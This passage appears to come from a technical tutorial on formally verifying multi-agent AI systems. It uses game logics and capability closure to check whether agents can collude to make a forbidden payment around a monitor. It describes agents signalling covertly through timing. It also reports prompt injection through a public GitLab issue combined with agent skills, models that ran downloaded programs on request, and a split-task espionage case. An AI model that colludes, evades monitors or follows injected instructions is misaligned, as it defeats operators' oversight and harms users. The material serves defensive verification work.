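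Their example of the last kind also has a payment version. Suppose M can freeze the account only once, for one step. If Q tries to pay in that step, M catches it and closes the account for good. If Q is waiting, M has used up its freeze and Q can pay safely afterwards. Q can try to pay with a probability of 1% in each step. M's freeze then has a 1% chance of catching Q, whenever M uses it, and if M never uses it, Q eventually pays. Q therefore succeeds with a probability of at least 99%, and it can get closer to 100% by trying less often. But if Q never tries while M still has its freeze, M can hold it in reserve and Q never pays.

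De Alfaro and colleagues give algorithms that find the states in each category. The algorithms run in time linear in the size of the model for sure winning and quadratic for the other two categories. If the model contains chance events, they require only whether each probability is 0, 1 or in between. An operator can therefore find out whether a payment is practically certain without estimating any odds.

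A simpler safeguard is to check ⟨⟨M⟩⟩ G ¬paid alongside the original formula. If it is true, randomness cannot help P and Q, because M has a strategy that works on every run. If it is false, P and Q can get a payment with positive probability by picking all their actions at random. Whatever M does in each step, at least one of their joint actions brings them closer to a payment, and they may pick it every time. If there are several outsiders, the formula should name all of them.

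### Adding probabilities to the logic

ATL's two verdicts don't show how likely a payment is. Suppose Q has ten channels. A random choice by Q succeeds 90% of the time if M can block only one channel, and 10% of the time if M can block nine. In both cases, the verdicts are that P and Q cannot force a payment and that M cannot prevent one.

Probabilistic versions of ATL add a threshold to the coalition brackets. Belardinelli, Jamroga and colleagues (2024), in *Verification of Stochastic Multi-Agent Systems with Forgetful Strategies*, study one such logic. In it, the formula

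⟨⟨P, Q⟩⟩≥0.5 F paid

means that P and Q have a joint strategy that makes the probability of a payment at least 0.5, whatever M does. The formula is true in the two-channel model without retries, but it becomes false if the threshold is 0.6. These answers assume that the coalition's members may choose at random. If the logic allows them only deterministic strategies, the formula is false for every threshold above zero, because M's best reply always blocks the payment. An operator who uses a probabilistic tool therefore has to know which kind of strategy it considers.

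Belardinelli and colleagues illustrate the logic with security games, in which defenders with limited resources cover some targets while an attacker picks one to attack. Researchers have used such games to study how to protect wildlife from poachers. A monitor that can block only some of the payment channels faces the same problem as the defenders.

The logic can also describe chance events outside the agents' control, such as whether a web service is available. Past observations may supply the odds. The claim that a payment is unlikely now has a formula as well:

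⟨⟨∅⟩⟩≤0.01 F paid

This means the probability of a payment is at most 1% whatever the agents do. This claim is false in the original payment model, where all three agents are free to cooperate. To get a more informative answer, the operator has to replace some of that freedom with estimated probabilities, for instance by treating M as an unreliable device that freezes the account 90% of the time.

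The extra expressive power can make checking harder. Belardinelli and colleagues examine agents that see only part of the state and have no memory. They prove that a program can check formulas in their logic in exponential time when the coalition may choose actions at random. A program cannot try every such strategy, because there are infinitely many ways to set the probabilities.

PRISM-games, an extension of the probabilistic model checker PRISM, analyses games in which agents take turns or move at the same time. It can compute the highest probability with which P and Q can guarantee a payment, which is 0.5 in the two-channel model, and construct a strategy for them. It also handles rewards, which are numbers attached to states or actions, so an operator could use it to calculate an expected financial loss. For agents whose goals are not directly opposed, it can look for equilibria, in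 which no side gains by changing only its own strategy.

### Rules that no single run can break

Every formula so far depends on the label "paid", and the check is useful only if the labels capture what the operator wants to forbid. A single fraudulent payment is a failure. For other rules, the operator may care how badly the rule is violated. For example, a rule that every registered account has an approval on file might be violated briefly and then hold again.

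*Robust Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* (Murano, Neider and Zimmermann) replaces true and false with five grades for such rules: a condition may hold always, at all but finitely many points, at infinitely many points, at least once, or never. The logic gives the best grade a coalition can guarantee, and checking it still takes polynomial time.

Some rules are harder to express because no single run can violate them. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that arranges a meeting. The user allows it to reveal when they are free or busy, but not why. If the user's existing meeting is an ordinary one, the assistant offers slot 10. If it is a confidential job interview, the assistant offers slot 11, even though the same slots are free. Either offer is acceptable on its own, but comparing them shows that the choice of slot depends on why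 the user is busy, so somebody who knew this pattern could learn something about the interview from the offer.

The rule requires the assistant to disclose the same things in any two runs that have the same request and the same free and busy slots. Pandey and colleagues prove that a monitor that sees only one run and never raises a false alarm cannot detect any violation of this rule. Any run, taken alone, obeys the rule, because it discloses the same things as itself. An alarm about that run would therefore be false for a system that only ever produced that run, so the monitor can never raise an alarm.

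This holds however capable the monitor is, but only if it never raises false alarms. A stricter monitor could block every disclosure after the assistant has read the reason for an appointment, but it would also block many harmless offers. The operator could also compare runs, during operation or in a later audit. Pandey and colleagues surveyed six existing protection mechanisms, and none of them compares runs.

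They also tested nine language models as judges on ten scenarios, three times each. When the judges received the actions one at a time, eight of them never blocked the leak. The ninth, Kimi-K2.6, blocked an action in 3 of 30 cases, but also in 1 of 30 harmless control cases, so it probably hadn't detected the leak. All nine always blocked an obvious violation, in which the assistant forwarded information to an outsider. When the judges received both runs together, eight detected the leak in all 30 cases and Llama-4-Maverick detected it in 17.

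These results measure how well the judges detect a leak that the researchers constructed. They don't show how often assistants leak information this way. Pandey and colleagues found no such leak in 80 trials with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the assistant, so the rate is at most 3.7% with 95% confidence.

Qwen3-30B did break a different rule, which limits how much an assistant may disclose in total. It exceeded the limit in 22 of 60 runs, although each disclosure was acceptable by itself. A guard that compared each action with the task's purpose barely helped, leaving 20 violations in 60 runs, while a guard that kept a running total prevented all of them. A second model, Gemma-4, never exceeded the limit, even without a guard.

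Ordinary ATL can handle the limit on total disclosure. The modeller adds the running total to the state and labels the states where the total is too high, and the operator then checks whether a coalition can force one of them. The rule about reasons needs a different model, because ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ F forbidden requires a forbidden state within each run. The modeller can put two copies of the system side by side in one model and label the states where the copies have the same free slots but the assistant offers different ones. Pandey and colleagues use this construction to generate examples of leaks automatically.

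The answer to a question about permissions, however, is predictable. An assistant that can read the reason and choose among several free slots can always make its offer depend on the reason. The operator can remove that ability by giving the assistant a calendar tool that returns only free and busy times. The model must then also represent that the assistant can't tell the two copies apart.

### Turning a written rule into a formula

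Operators usually write their rules in ordinary language, and someone has to translate them into formulas. Aruta, Improta and colleagues (2026), in *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs*, tested whether language models can do this. Two experts wrote 1,100 sentences with matching formulas in ATL or ATL\*, and the researchers held back 218 of these pairs for the test.

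| Model | Preparation | Correct translations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Instructions only | 69.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | Instructions and a few examples | 85.6% |
| Qwen-Coder-7B | Instructions and a few examples | 46.3% |
| Qwen-Coder-7B | Additional training, instructions and a few examples | 84.4% |

The two best results are statistically indistinguishable, so a firm that wants to keep its security rules in-house can train a small model on its own computers and expect it to be about as accurate as GPT-5.4. Both get roughly one sentence in seven wrong.

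These figures are estimates because another language model, Llama-3.3-70B, judged every translation that did not exactly match the experts' formula. It agreed with human experts in 82% of 598 audited cases, which were deliberately chosen to include many disputed ones. The test sentences also came from the researchers, not from real deployments, so an operator's own rules may be harder or easier to translate.

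Ambiguous sentences were the hardest to translate. "Every rover can guarantee that it will never enter a hazardous area" may mean that each rover can do so alone, or that the rovers can do so together. A translation counted as correct only if it gave both readings. GPT-5.4 gave both for 68% of ambiguous sentences and the trained Qwen model for 63%, while the top systems translated 85% to 88% of unambiguous sentences correctly. The test set had only 31 ambiguous sentences, so the exact figures are uncertain.

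The same ambiguity matters in the payment deployment. A rule such as "P and Q must not be able to pay an unapproved account" has two readings:

- Neither agent can do it alone: ¬⟨⟨P⟩⟩ F paid and ¬⟨⟨Q⟩⟩ F paid.
- They cannot do it together: ¬⟨⟨P, Q⟩⟩ F paid.

If M cannot freeze the account, the first reading is true in s0 and the second is false. A translator that picked the wrong reading would reassure the operator even though P and Q can force the payment.

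Aruta and colleagues connected their translator to the model checker VITAMIN, which rejects formulas with faulty syntax but cannot check whether a well-formed formula has the intended meaning. The operator can test the meaning by running the formula on small models where the right answer is known. For example, a formula that is supposed to rule out joint action by P and Q should be false in the payment model without the freeze. The formula about each agent alone is true in that model, so it fails the test.

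## A simpler check for capabilities that only add up

An operator who doesn't trust M to act needs to know whether the agents' tools make a payment possible at all. The operator can check this with little computation by using capability closure, provided that nobody opposes the coalition and nobody loses a capability after gaining it.

Spera models such a system as a set of capabilities and a set of rules. A capability can be a tool, a piece of data or an outcome such as "paid". Each rule has a set of preconditions S and a set of results T, and whoever has everything in S also gets everything in T. The closure of a starting set A, written cl(A), is the smallest set that contains A and satisfies every rule. The operator marks some capabilities as forbidden, and A is safe if cl(A) contains none of them.

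The following algorithm computes the closure. It keeps a worklist of unprocessed capabilities and a count of the missing preconditions for each rule.

```
closure(A):
    reached = A
    worklist = A
    for each rule: missing[rule] = number of its preconditions
    while worklist is not empty:
        take a capability c out of worklist
        for each rule that has c among its preconditions:
            missing[rule] = missing[rule] - 1
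            if missing[rule] = 0:
                add its results that are not yet in reached
                    to both reached and worklist
    return reached
```

With n capabilities, m rules and at most k preconditions per rule, this check takes time at most proportional to n + mk, as long as each rule has only a few results. Each capability enters the worklist at most once, and each counter drops at most k times. So forty independent facts need at most forty passes through the main loop, while a game model of them would have over a trillion states.

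*Capability Safety as Datalog* (Spera, 2026) proves that these rules are equivalent to propositional Datalog, a simple database language with rules of the form "if p and q, then r". An operator can therefore compute closures with existing database software.

### Two safe agents that are unsafe together

Spera's central theorem is that two safe sets of capabilities can have an unsafe union. The proof needs only three capabilities (u₁, u₂ and a forbidden f) and one rule, {u₁, u₂} → f.

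- cl({u₁}) = {u₁}, because the rule also needs u₂. This set is safe.
- cl({u₂}) = {u₂}, because the rule also needs u₁. This set is safe too.
- cl({u₁, u₂}) = {u₁, u₂, f}, which is unsafe.

P and Q are an example, with "register" as u₁, "pay" as u₂ and "paid" as f.

The result depends on a rule with at least two preconditions. If every rule had only one, each capability in the pooled closure would trace back through a chain of rules to a single starting capability. The agent with that starting capability could follow the same chain alone, so checking agents one at a time would be enough.

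*When Safe Skills Collide* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes the theorem as an existence proof. It shows that individually safe agents can be unsafe together, but not how often this happens in practice.

### Checking a coalition against a list

A minimal unsafe set is an unsafe set that becomes safe if it loses any one of its capabilities. Spera proves that a coalition of individually safe agents is unsafe exactly when their pooled capabilities include a minimal unsafe set. Removing capabilities one by one from an unsafe pool, for as long as the rest stays unsafe, leaves a minimal unsafe set. Conversely, a pool that includes an unsafe set is unsafe, because extra capabilities never shrink the closure.

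An operator can therefore list the minimal unsafe sets once and check each new coalition against the list. If the list has b sets and the agents hold c capabilities in total, each check takes time proportional to b × c. But computing the pooled closure takes O(n + mk) time and requires no list, so the list saves time only if it is short.

The list of minimal unsafe sets of tools can be very long. Suppose a forbidden transfer needs twenty different approvals, and each approval has its own two tools, either of which can produce it. Forty-one rules describe this system, but it has 2²⁰ minimal unsafe sets, more than a million. *Enumerating maximal consistent closed sets in closure systems* (2021) applies an algorithm by Lucchesi and Osborn that can also compile this list. The time to find the next set grows at most polynomially with the size of the input and the number of sets already found,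 so the algorithm is practical when there are few sets.

Spera also claims that deciding whether a given set is minimal unsafe is coNP-complete, which would rule out a fast algorithm on the usual assumptions. That can't be right unless P = NP, because there is a fast test. It computes the closure of the set, then the closure of each version with one capability removed. The set is minimal unsafe if the first closure contains a forbidden capability and none of the others does. For a set of ten capabilities, this takes eleven closures.

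The list is also useless if it is incomplete. The telecoms example in *From Workflow Automation to Capability Closure* has twelve capabilities, two of them forbidden: changing payment details and exporting account data in bulk. Three of its six rules matter here:

- Classifying a customer's request gives access to billing history.
- Classifying the request and looking up the customer together give access to payment records.
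- Billing history and payment records together allow a bulk export.

By these rules, the billing agent and the payment agent can each reach the bulk export alone, because both can classify requests and look up customers. The third agent, which handles services, can also reach it alone. The example therefore doesn't show what it is meant to show, which is that the billing and payment agents are safe separately but unsafe together.

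The published list has two minimal unsafe sets: billing history with payment records, and changing payment details. The complete list has five, and the missing three are classification with customer lookup, classification with payment records, and the bulk export by itself. In a worked session, the published check accepts as safe a starting set of classification and customer lookup. But the closure printed next to this verdict contains billing history and payment records, which the published list marks as unsafe together. Running the worklist algorithm to the end would also have found the bulk export.

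### Updating the closure after a change

Suppose the operator already knows the closure C of a coalition's capabilities and adds a rule S → T. If C lacks any of the preconditions in S, the new rule has no effect on C. Otherwise, the program adds T to C and continues the worklist algorithm. Deleting a rule cannot add anything to the closure, so a safe coalition stays safe. The same reasoning applies when agents join or leave.

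| Change | Can a safe coalition become unsafe? | Worst-case cost of updating the closure |
|---|---|---|
| Add a rule with a missing precondition | No | One look at each precondition |
| Add a rule whose preconditions are all present | Yes | O(n + mk) |
| Delete a rule | No | O(n + mk) |
| An agent joins | Yes | O(n + mk) |
| An agent leaves | No | O(n + mk) |

These rules update the closure but not the list of minimal unsafe sets. Suppose a new rule makes x and y together yield a forbidden capability, and the current coalition has neither. Its closure doesn't change, but {x, y} is now a minimal unsafe set. An operator still using the old list could later admit an agent that has both. The update procedure in the telecoms example has this gap because it doesn't recompile the list. After a deletion, an old list can only cause false alarms.

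For deletions, Spera uses a database technique called "delete and rederive". The program removes every conclusion that depended on the deleted rule, then restores those that other rules still support. If the change affects d conclusions, the update takes O(d(n + mk)) time. This can be much faster than recomputing Spera's wider audit, which also looks for capabilities the coalition could safely add and takes O(n(n + mk)) time. For the closure alone, these bounds show no advantage over recomputing from scratch.

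### How common joint preconditions are

Spera looked for rules with several preconditions in 900 trajectories (records of the steps in tool-using tasks) from two public benchmarks. Of these trajectories, 42.6% contained at least one such rule. The share was 47.4% in ToolBench G3 and 36.5% in TaskBench.

For ToolBench, a program inferred the dependencies, counting a joint precondition when a capability needed several others together and no single one could have unlocked it. For TaskBench, the labels came from the benchmark's own dependency graphs. Two people also labelled a tenth of the trajectories by hand. Their agreement on the ToolBench sample had a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. This shows that people can apply the definition consistently, but it doesn't measure how often the program was right. Spera acknowledges that the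 program may systematically count too many or too few dependencies, and lists replications on two more benchmarks as pending.

The 42.6% measures dependencies between tools, not harm. In Spera's travel example, booking a flight requires both a price and a visa check, a joint precondition that endangers no one. Spera also reports that a planner with a fixed workflow ignored a missing precondition in 38.2% of the cases with joint preconditions, but this planning error doesn't show that any agents reached a forbidden outcome. *Capability Safety as Datalog* wrongly describes the 900 trajectories as sessions from the telecoms example.

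Wang and colleagues come closer to measuring harm. They examined 1,520 skills from the marketplace ClawHub (skills are add-on packages of instructions and scripts for agents). On their own, 651 of these contained none of ten forbidden combinations of capabilities. A scanner flagged 22.25% of the 211,575 possible pairs of these 651 skills, for example because one skill could read files and the other could send data over the network. The scanner was designed to flag too much. After a human audit of 200 flagged cases, they estimate that 18.2% of the flags were real risks (95% confidence interval 11.3% to 27.4%).

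Whether an agent acts on such a risk depends heavily on its model. When asked directly to download and run a program, Claude Haiku 4.5 started the download in all 39 trials and tried to run the program in 36. Opus 4.7 stopped after the download, and Sonnet 4.6 refused. In a control experiment, models complied most often when they had no skills installed, so the pair of skills did not explain their compliance.

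*Detecting Insecure Compositions of Clean Agent Skills via Capability-Flow Graph Analysis* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports 612 insecure combinations among 13,598 skills that had passed ClawHub's security checks. In one, a skill that inspects GitLab projects reads instructions that an attacker has posted in a public issue. The agent then uses a second skill to install and run the attacker's project. Across nine pairings of agent software and language model, the attacks worked 79.2% of the time on average. Checks of single skills can still catch some of the insecure combinations, since only 13.7% consisted entirely of skills that another scanner had labelled safe.

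Complete applications show a similar pattern. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (2026) cites tests of 20 open-source agent applications in which 302 of 365 confirmed vulnerabilities required more than one tool. At least one real attack has also been of this general kind. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, a hacking group used Claude to split a cyber-espionage campaign into harmless-looking subtasks, which other Claude agents then carried out.

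To apply closure to real tools, an operator also needs a complete set of rules. *ACaM* (2026) points out that a language model chooses a tool by its description, while the tool's code determines what the tool can do. If the description of a reporting tool omits that it also uploads files, rules based on descriptions will omit the upload too, and the closure may look safe when it isn't.

### Two theorems that fail

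Spera claims that the closure has diminishing returns, a property that mathematicians call submodularity. It would mean that adding a capability to a larger set never gains more than adding it to a smaller set within it. The three-capability example above contradicts this. Starting from nothing:

| Capabilities added | Resulting closure | Number gained |
|---|---|---|
| u₁ | {u₁} | 1 |
| u₂ | {u₂} | 1 |
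| u₁ and u₂ | {u₁, u₂, f} | 3 |

Adding u₂ to the empty set gains one capability, but adding it to {u₁} gains two. The gain grows for the same reason that individually safe agents can be unsafe together, so the theorem conflicts with Spera's own central result. *Unsafe Only in Combination* likewise treats the risk from untrusted content, private data and an outside channel as superadditive, meaning that the combined risk exceeds the sum of the separate risks.

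Spera uses diminishing returns to guarantee that a greedy algorithm, which always adds the capability with the largest immediate gain, achieves at least 63% of the best possible total. The guarantee fails without diminishing returns. Suppose u₁ and u₂ unlock 100 further capabilities together but none separately, while w₁ and w₂ each unlock one. With two picks, the greedy algorithm takes w₁ and w₂ and gains four capabilities in total, whereas picking u₁ and u₂ would gain 102. The guarantee holds if every rule has a single precondition, but then computing the closure adds little to checking each agent separately.

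The other failure concerns Spera's list of capabilities that a coalition could safely acquire. The list relies on a "near-miss frontier", the set of capabilities that are safe to add and are the only missing precondition of some rule. According to Spera's First-Step Lemma, every safe addition that isn't already in the closure belongs to this frontier.

Consider a coalition with no capabilities and the single rule {u₁, u₂} → g, where g is harmless. Adding u₁ is safe, but the frontier is empty because the coalition lacks both preconditions, so neither is the only one missing. After the coalition gains u₁, the frontier contains u₂, and if the coalition then gains u₂, it also has g. Adding u₁ enlarges the closure even though no rule fires, because the closure now includes u₁ itself. The lemma's proof wrongly assumes that a rule must have fired whenever adding a capability enlarges the closure.

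Spera's audit also ranks a fixed number of capabilities by how much they would add to the closure. The ranking will omit u₁, u₂ and g if enough other capabilities would add more. The audit can therefore miss safe acquisitions, contrary to Spera's claim that it is complete.

Neither error affects the closure algorithm, the three-capability proof, the coalition criterion or the rules for updating the closure, because none of these relies on diminishing returns or the frontier. An operator can still test any proposed set of new capabilities by computing one closure. The test has to cover the whole set at once, since two additions that are each safe may be unsafe together.

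### Blocking, spending and timing

In the payment deployment, the closure of {register, pay} contains "paid" whether or not M can freeze the account. Adding "freeze" as a fourth capability doesn't help, because no addition can remove "paid" from the closure. The game model distinguishes the two cases, because P and Q can force the payment only if M cannot freeze the account. In *Capability Safety as Datalog*, Spera notes that systems with revocable capabilities need a different treatment.

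Closure also does not account for authority that an agent uses up. Suppose Q has a token good for one payment, and the operator forbids paying both of two registered accounts. One rule lets Q use the token to pay the first account, and another lets Q use it to pay the second. The closure contains both payments, although Q can make only one. Spera contrasts the framework with Petri nets, an older kind of model in which an action can consume what it needs.

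The closure also leaves out timing. Suppose P can register accounts only in the first week of the month, a registration lapses after a day, and Q can pay only on the last day of the month. No payment can go through, but the closure still contains "paid".

In all three cases the error is a false alarm. If the closure of all the agents' pooled capabilities contains nothing forbidden, and the rules cover every way of gaining a capability, then no forbidden outcome can happen, whatever M does. So an operator can compute the closure first and build a game model only for the forbidden outcomes it contains. The pool has to include every agent that might contribute, even by accident.

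## Agents with private information and memory

The game-model checks so far let P, Q and M each choose actions based on the whole state, but a language model chooses its next action based on the text in its context. That text includes its instructions, the messages it has received and the results of its own tool calls. Each agent in a team usually has a separate context. If the payment system returns a warning to P, Q cannot act on it unless something copies the warning into Q's context.

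### What an agent can tell apart

Two states s and t are indistinguishable to agent a, written s ~ₐ t, if a sees the same thing in both. The modeller adds one such relation per agent, which sorts the states into groups that look alike to that agent. The agent must have the same available actions throughout a group, since a difference in its tools would reveal where it was. (A permission change can inform an agent in the same way.)

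A uniform strategy picks the same action in all states that the agent cannot tell apart, so σ(s) = σ(t) whenever s ~ₐ t. In a joint strategy, each member's strategy must be uniform for that member. The syntax of ATL formulas does not change, but a coalition now has fewer strategies to choose from.

In the earlier two-channel game, Q and M chose their channels at the same time. Suppose instead that M first commits to blocking one channel, and that P sees which one but Q does not.

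| State | Situation | Choice | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| s0 | Account unregistered | P registers or waits | s1 or s0 |
| s1 | Account registered | M blocks channel 1 or channel 2 | b1 or b2 |
| b1 | Channel 1 closed | Q pays through 1, pays through 2 or waits | s3, s2 or b1 |
| b2 | Channel 2 closed | Q pays through 1, pays through 2 or waits | s2, s3 or b2 |

As before, s2 means paid and s3 means frozen, and both are final. Q cannot tell b1 from b2, so a uniform strategy must choose the same action for Q in both. Paying through channel 1 fails in b1, paying through channel 2 fails in b2, and waiting achieves nothing. The formula ⟨⟨P, Q⟩⟩ F paid is therefore false in s0, even though P will know which channel is open. This safety is weak, because Q can still pick a channel at random and succeed half the time.

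Now suppose P can send Q a message in b1 or b2. The message leads to a new state, t1 or t2, where the same channel is closed but Q knows which one. P registers the account and reports the block. Q waits for the report and pays through the open channel. Every run reaches s2 in four steps, so P and Q can force the payment. The message raises Q's chance of success from one half to certainty, even though neither agent has gained a payment tool.

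The members of a coalition can agree on a plan beforehand without a channel in the model, but they need one to share what they see during the run. The model should therefore include chat, shared files, shared memory and any text field that one agent can write and another can read. The direction of a channel also matters, since one from Q to P would not help here. *Model Checking Strategic Abilities in Information-sharing Systems* also includes private data-sharing between processes in the systems it verifies, partly because of collusion attacks.

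### Memory and signals

An agent with memory can base its action on everything it has seen so far. Two histories are indistinguishable to it if they have the same length and look the same at every step. Arias, Jamroga and colleagues (2023), in *Strategic (Timed) Computation Tree Logic*, set out the four resulting types of strategy:

| | Without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|
| Full information | Action depends on the current state | Action depends on all states so far |
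| Partial information | Action depends on what the agent sees now | Action depends on all it has seen so far |

Memory doesn't help Q in the hidden-block model without messages, because Q has seen the same things whichever channel M blocked. It does help in a shell game from *Reasoning about Strategic Abilities*, by Bulling, Jamroga and Popovici. One player puts a ball in one of two open shells while the other watches, and then turns both shells over. The second player can always find the ball by remembering where it went, but a player without memory has to guess.

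Agents with memory can also signal without a message tool. Suppose M chooses which channel to block before P registers the account, and Q sees only whether the account is registered. P registers at once if M has blocked channel 1, and waits one step if M has blocked channel 2. Q works out from the timing which channel is blocked and pays through the other. The definition allows this because histories of different lengths never look the same, so an agent with memory always knows how many steps have passed. Real agents may not know this, but they could work it out from timestamps in their tool results. Removing the chat tool therefore may not stop P from communicating with Q.

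### Guessing right and knowing how

Suppose the hidden-block model is already in b1. The strategy "pay through channel 2" is uniform, and it works on every run from b1, but Q has no way of knowing that. Whether P and Q can force the payment from b1 depends on which of two definitions the check uses:

- **Objective ability:** some uniform strategy works from the actual state. P and Q have this ability in b1, because a lucky choice counts.
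- **Subjective ability:** one uniform strategy works from every state that at least one member considers possible. P and Q lack this ability, because the strategy would also have to work in b2.

Jamroga gives the example of a doctor who has treatments for two diseases with the same symptoms. One of the treatments will work, so the doctor has the objective ability to cure the patient at once. To have the subjective ability, the doctor must first order a blood test and remember the result.

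Logicians usually adopt the subjective definition, which suits an agent that has to find its own plan. The objective definition is better for a safety check, because the coalition's members may only have to carry out a plan given to them by someone who knows more than they do, such as an attacker who emails them "use channel 2".

The subjective definition also breaks the rule that a coalition can force whatever a smaller coalition within it can force. Suppose M has decided not to freeze a registered account, and Q knows this but P does not. Q acting alone has the subjective ability to force the payment, but P and Q together do not, because their plan would also have to work in the frozen state that P considers possible. An operator who checked only the largest coalitions would miss that Q can force the payment alone.

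Nested formulas cause another problem, because the usual definition treats an agent with memory as having forgotten everything it had seen when the inner formula begins. Bulling and colleagues show the effect in the shell game. At the start, the second player can be sure of winning, yet the first player can reach a state where, according to the formula, the second player no longer has that ability. A check of ⟨⟨P⟩⟩ F ⟨⟨Q⟩⟩ F paid could miss an attack in the same way. With objective ability, the forgetting doesn't change the verdict.

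The objective definition also has a drawback when the system depends on secrets. If a payment requires a six-digit code, typing the right code is a uniform strategy, so P and Q would count as able to pay even if they didn't know the code. The operator can avoid this by modelling the choice of code as an outsider's move and starting the check before that move, so that a strategy must work for every possible code. The hidden-block model has this form when the check starts in s0, where the two definitions agree because every agent recognises s0. If the code may already have leaked, the operator should start the check after the outsider's move.

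### What the members know together

In b1, P knows which channel is open and Q has the tool to use it. Each member has only part of what the attack requires, so it matters whether they can combine their knowledge. Distributed knowledge is what they could work out by pooling all their information. After pooling, a state remains possible only if every member considered it possible before.

Jamroga illustrates this with a company that needs to know whether the economy is bad, good for small firms or dominated by a few large ones. One expert can tell only whether a few large firms dominate, and another only whether the economy is bad. When conditions favour small firms, neither expert can identify a successful plan alone, but together they can, by ruling out the other two conditions.

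The agents who can work out a plan need not be the ones who can carry it out. In another of Jamroga's examples, a safe opens when agents at different locations send the right binary digits at the same moment, and one wrong digit sets off an alarm. Take the smallest version, with three agents and three digits:

- Agent 1 knows the first digit and whether the second matches it.
- Agent 2 knows only whether the second digit matches each of its neighbours.
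- Agent 3 knows the third digit and whether the second matches it.

Agents 1 and 2 can work out the whole code together, but they cannot open the safe without agent 3. An operator who chooses which coalitions to check by looking only at the agents' tools may therefore leave out an agent whose knowledge matters.

The time at which members pool their information also matters. Pooling it in s0 wouldn't help P and Q, because M has not chosen a channel yet, so they have to keep sharing what they see during the run. Dima, Enea and Guelev (2010), in *Model-Checking an Alternating-time Temporal Logic with Knowledge, Imperfect Information, Perfect Recall*, model this with an imaginary supervisor that receives every member's observations and tells each member what to do. Such a coalition behaves like a single agent that sees whatever any of its members sees.

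### What partial views do to the algorithm

The backward iteration no longer works, because it tests each state separately. In the hidden-block model without messages, b1 passes the test because Q can pay through channel 2, and b2 passes because Q can pay through channel 1, but no uniform strategy can do both. *Pretty Good Strategies and Where to Find Them* (Jamroga and Kurpiewski, 2023) reports that most methods for uniform strategies must try every strategy in the worst case, and that there are usually far more strategies than states.

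A program can easily check a proposed strategy without memory by removing all transitions that the strategy rules out and testing whether every remaining run reaches the goal. Finding a strategy is hard, which makes checking the operator's formula NP-complete. Checking ATL formulas in general is Δ₂ᴾ-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems that a program could solve in polynomial time if it could repeatedly call a solver for NP problems.

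Jamroga presents a proof by Schobbens that the problem is NP-hard even for a single agent with an "eventually" goal. The proof turns a logic puzzle with true-or-false variables into a game. The agent chooses a value each time a variable comes up. All states for the same variable look alike to the agent, so a uniform strategy always gives that variable the same value. The agent can force the goal exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

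Checking whether a coalition can force an outcome in the next step takes polynomial time for one or two agents but is NP-hard for three or more.

When agents have both private information and memory, no algorithm can correctly determine for every model whether a coalition can force an outcome. Alur and colleagues had announced this result, citing a personal communication from Yannakakis, but the first full proof to be published was in Dima and Ţiplea's *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable* (2011). Their proof uses three agents. Two form the coalition and each see only part of the state, while the third, who is outside the coalition, sees all of it.

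The proof turns any Turing machine, an idealised computer with an unlimited tape, into a finite game. Agent 3's choices create more and more possible runs, and neighbouring runs represent neighbouring parts of the tape. Agent 1 cannot tell some pairs of neighbouring runs apart, and agent 2 cannot tell other pairs apart. Each agent must act the same way in runs it cannot tell apart, and these constraints carry information along the tape. To stay in states labelled "ok", the two agents must simulate the machine correctly. The formula ⟨⟨1, 2⟩⟩ G ok is therefore true exactly when the machine never halts, which no program can decide for every machine.

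This formula uses "always", whereas the operator's formula uses "eventually". For "eventually" goals, *Decidability results for ATL\* with imperfect information and perfect recall* (Berthon, Maubert and Murano, 2018) cites an older undecidability proof by Peterson, Reif and Azhar. Jamroga cautions that the games in the older proof are defined by Turing machines, so the result does not automatically apply to finite models.

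Undecidability doesn't make every model intractable. The hidden-block model has three agents too, and a few lines of reasoning settle it. Researchers have also found whole classes of models that a program can check even though the agents have memory:

| Restriction on the coalition or model | Result |
|---|---|
| Only one member | EXPTIME-complete |
| Members pool what they see | Decidable |
| All actions are public | 2EXPTIME-complete, for a logic that can also express knowledge |
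| Agents can be ranked so that each sees at least as much as the next | Decidable for ATL\*, but no fixed tower of exponentials bounds the running time |

The result on public actions comes from *Verification of Multi-agent Systems with Imperfect Information and Public Actions*, by Belardinelli, Lomuscio and colleagues. An operator could meet their condition, and make the system easier to verify, by showing every agent a log of all actions. In the hidden-block model, however, this would make the system less safe, because Q would see which channel M had blocked, and P and Q could then force the payment.

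Limiting memory also makes the problem decidable, because the modeller can build a bounded memory into the states. A language model's context is finite, so this approach works in principle, but there are far too many possible contexts to list. A practical model must record only the facts that matter, such as whether Q has received P's report.

### Full information as a fallback

An operator can often avoid these difficulties by first running the ordinary check, which assumes full information and takes linear time. Every uniform strategy is also available to a fully informed coalition, so if P and Q cannot force a payment with full information, they cannot force one with less. This also holds when the agents have memory, because memory adds no power under full information.

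This method can raise false alarms. In the hidden-block model without messages, the forcing region starts as {s2}. States b1 and b2 join in the first round, s1 in the second because both of M's choices lead into the region, and s0 in the third. The method therefore reports that P and Q can force the payment, although they have no uniform strategy for it. The recorded attack is not uniform because it has Q pay through channel 2 in b1 and through channel 1 in b2.

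Jamroga and Kurpiewski's algorithm starts from such an attack and tries to remove the conflicting choices. If it finds a uniform strategy that always works, the alarm is real. If it doesn't, the question remains open. They tested the algorithm on random models and a drone benchmark. In models where only a few states look alike to the agent, it found such strategies when two other methods consistently failed.

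Pooled knowledge offers a check between the two extremes. It gives the coalition everything its members see but nothing that is hidden from all of them. The program has to track sets of states that the pool considers possible, and a model with n states has up to 2ⁿ − 1 such sets, so this check can take much longer than the ordinary one. For the formula ⟨⟨P, Q⟩⟩ F paid in s0, the verdicts are:

| What P and Q see | Full information | Pooled knowledge | Separate views |
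|---|---|---|---|
| Neither sees the block | Can force | Cannot force | Cannot force |
| P sees it but cannot tell Q | Can force | Can force | Cannot force |
| P sees it and can tell Q | Can force | Can force | Can force |

The pooled verdict in the second row is a false alarm only if the model includes every way P might inform Q. An operator who isn't sure it does should treat the alarm as real.

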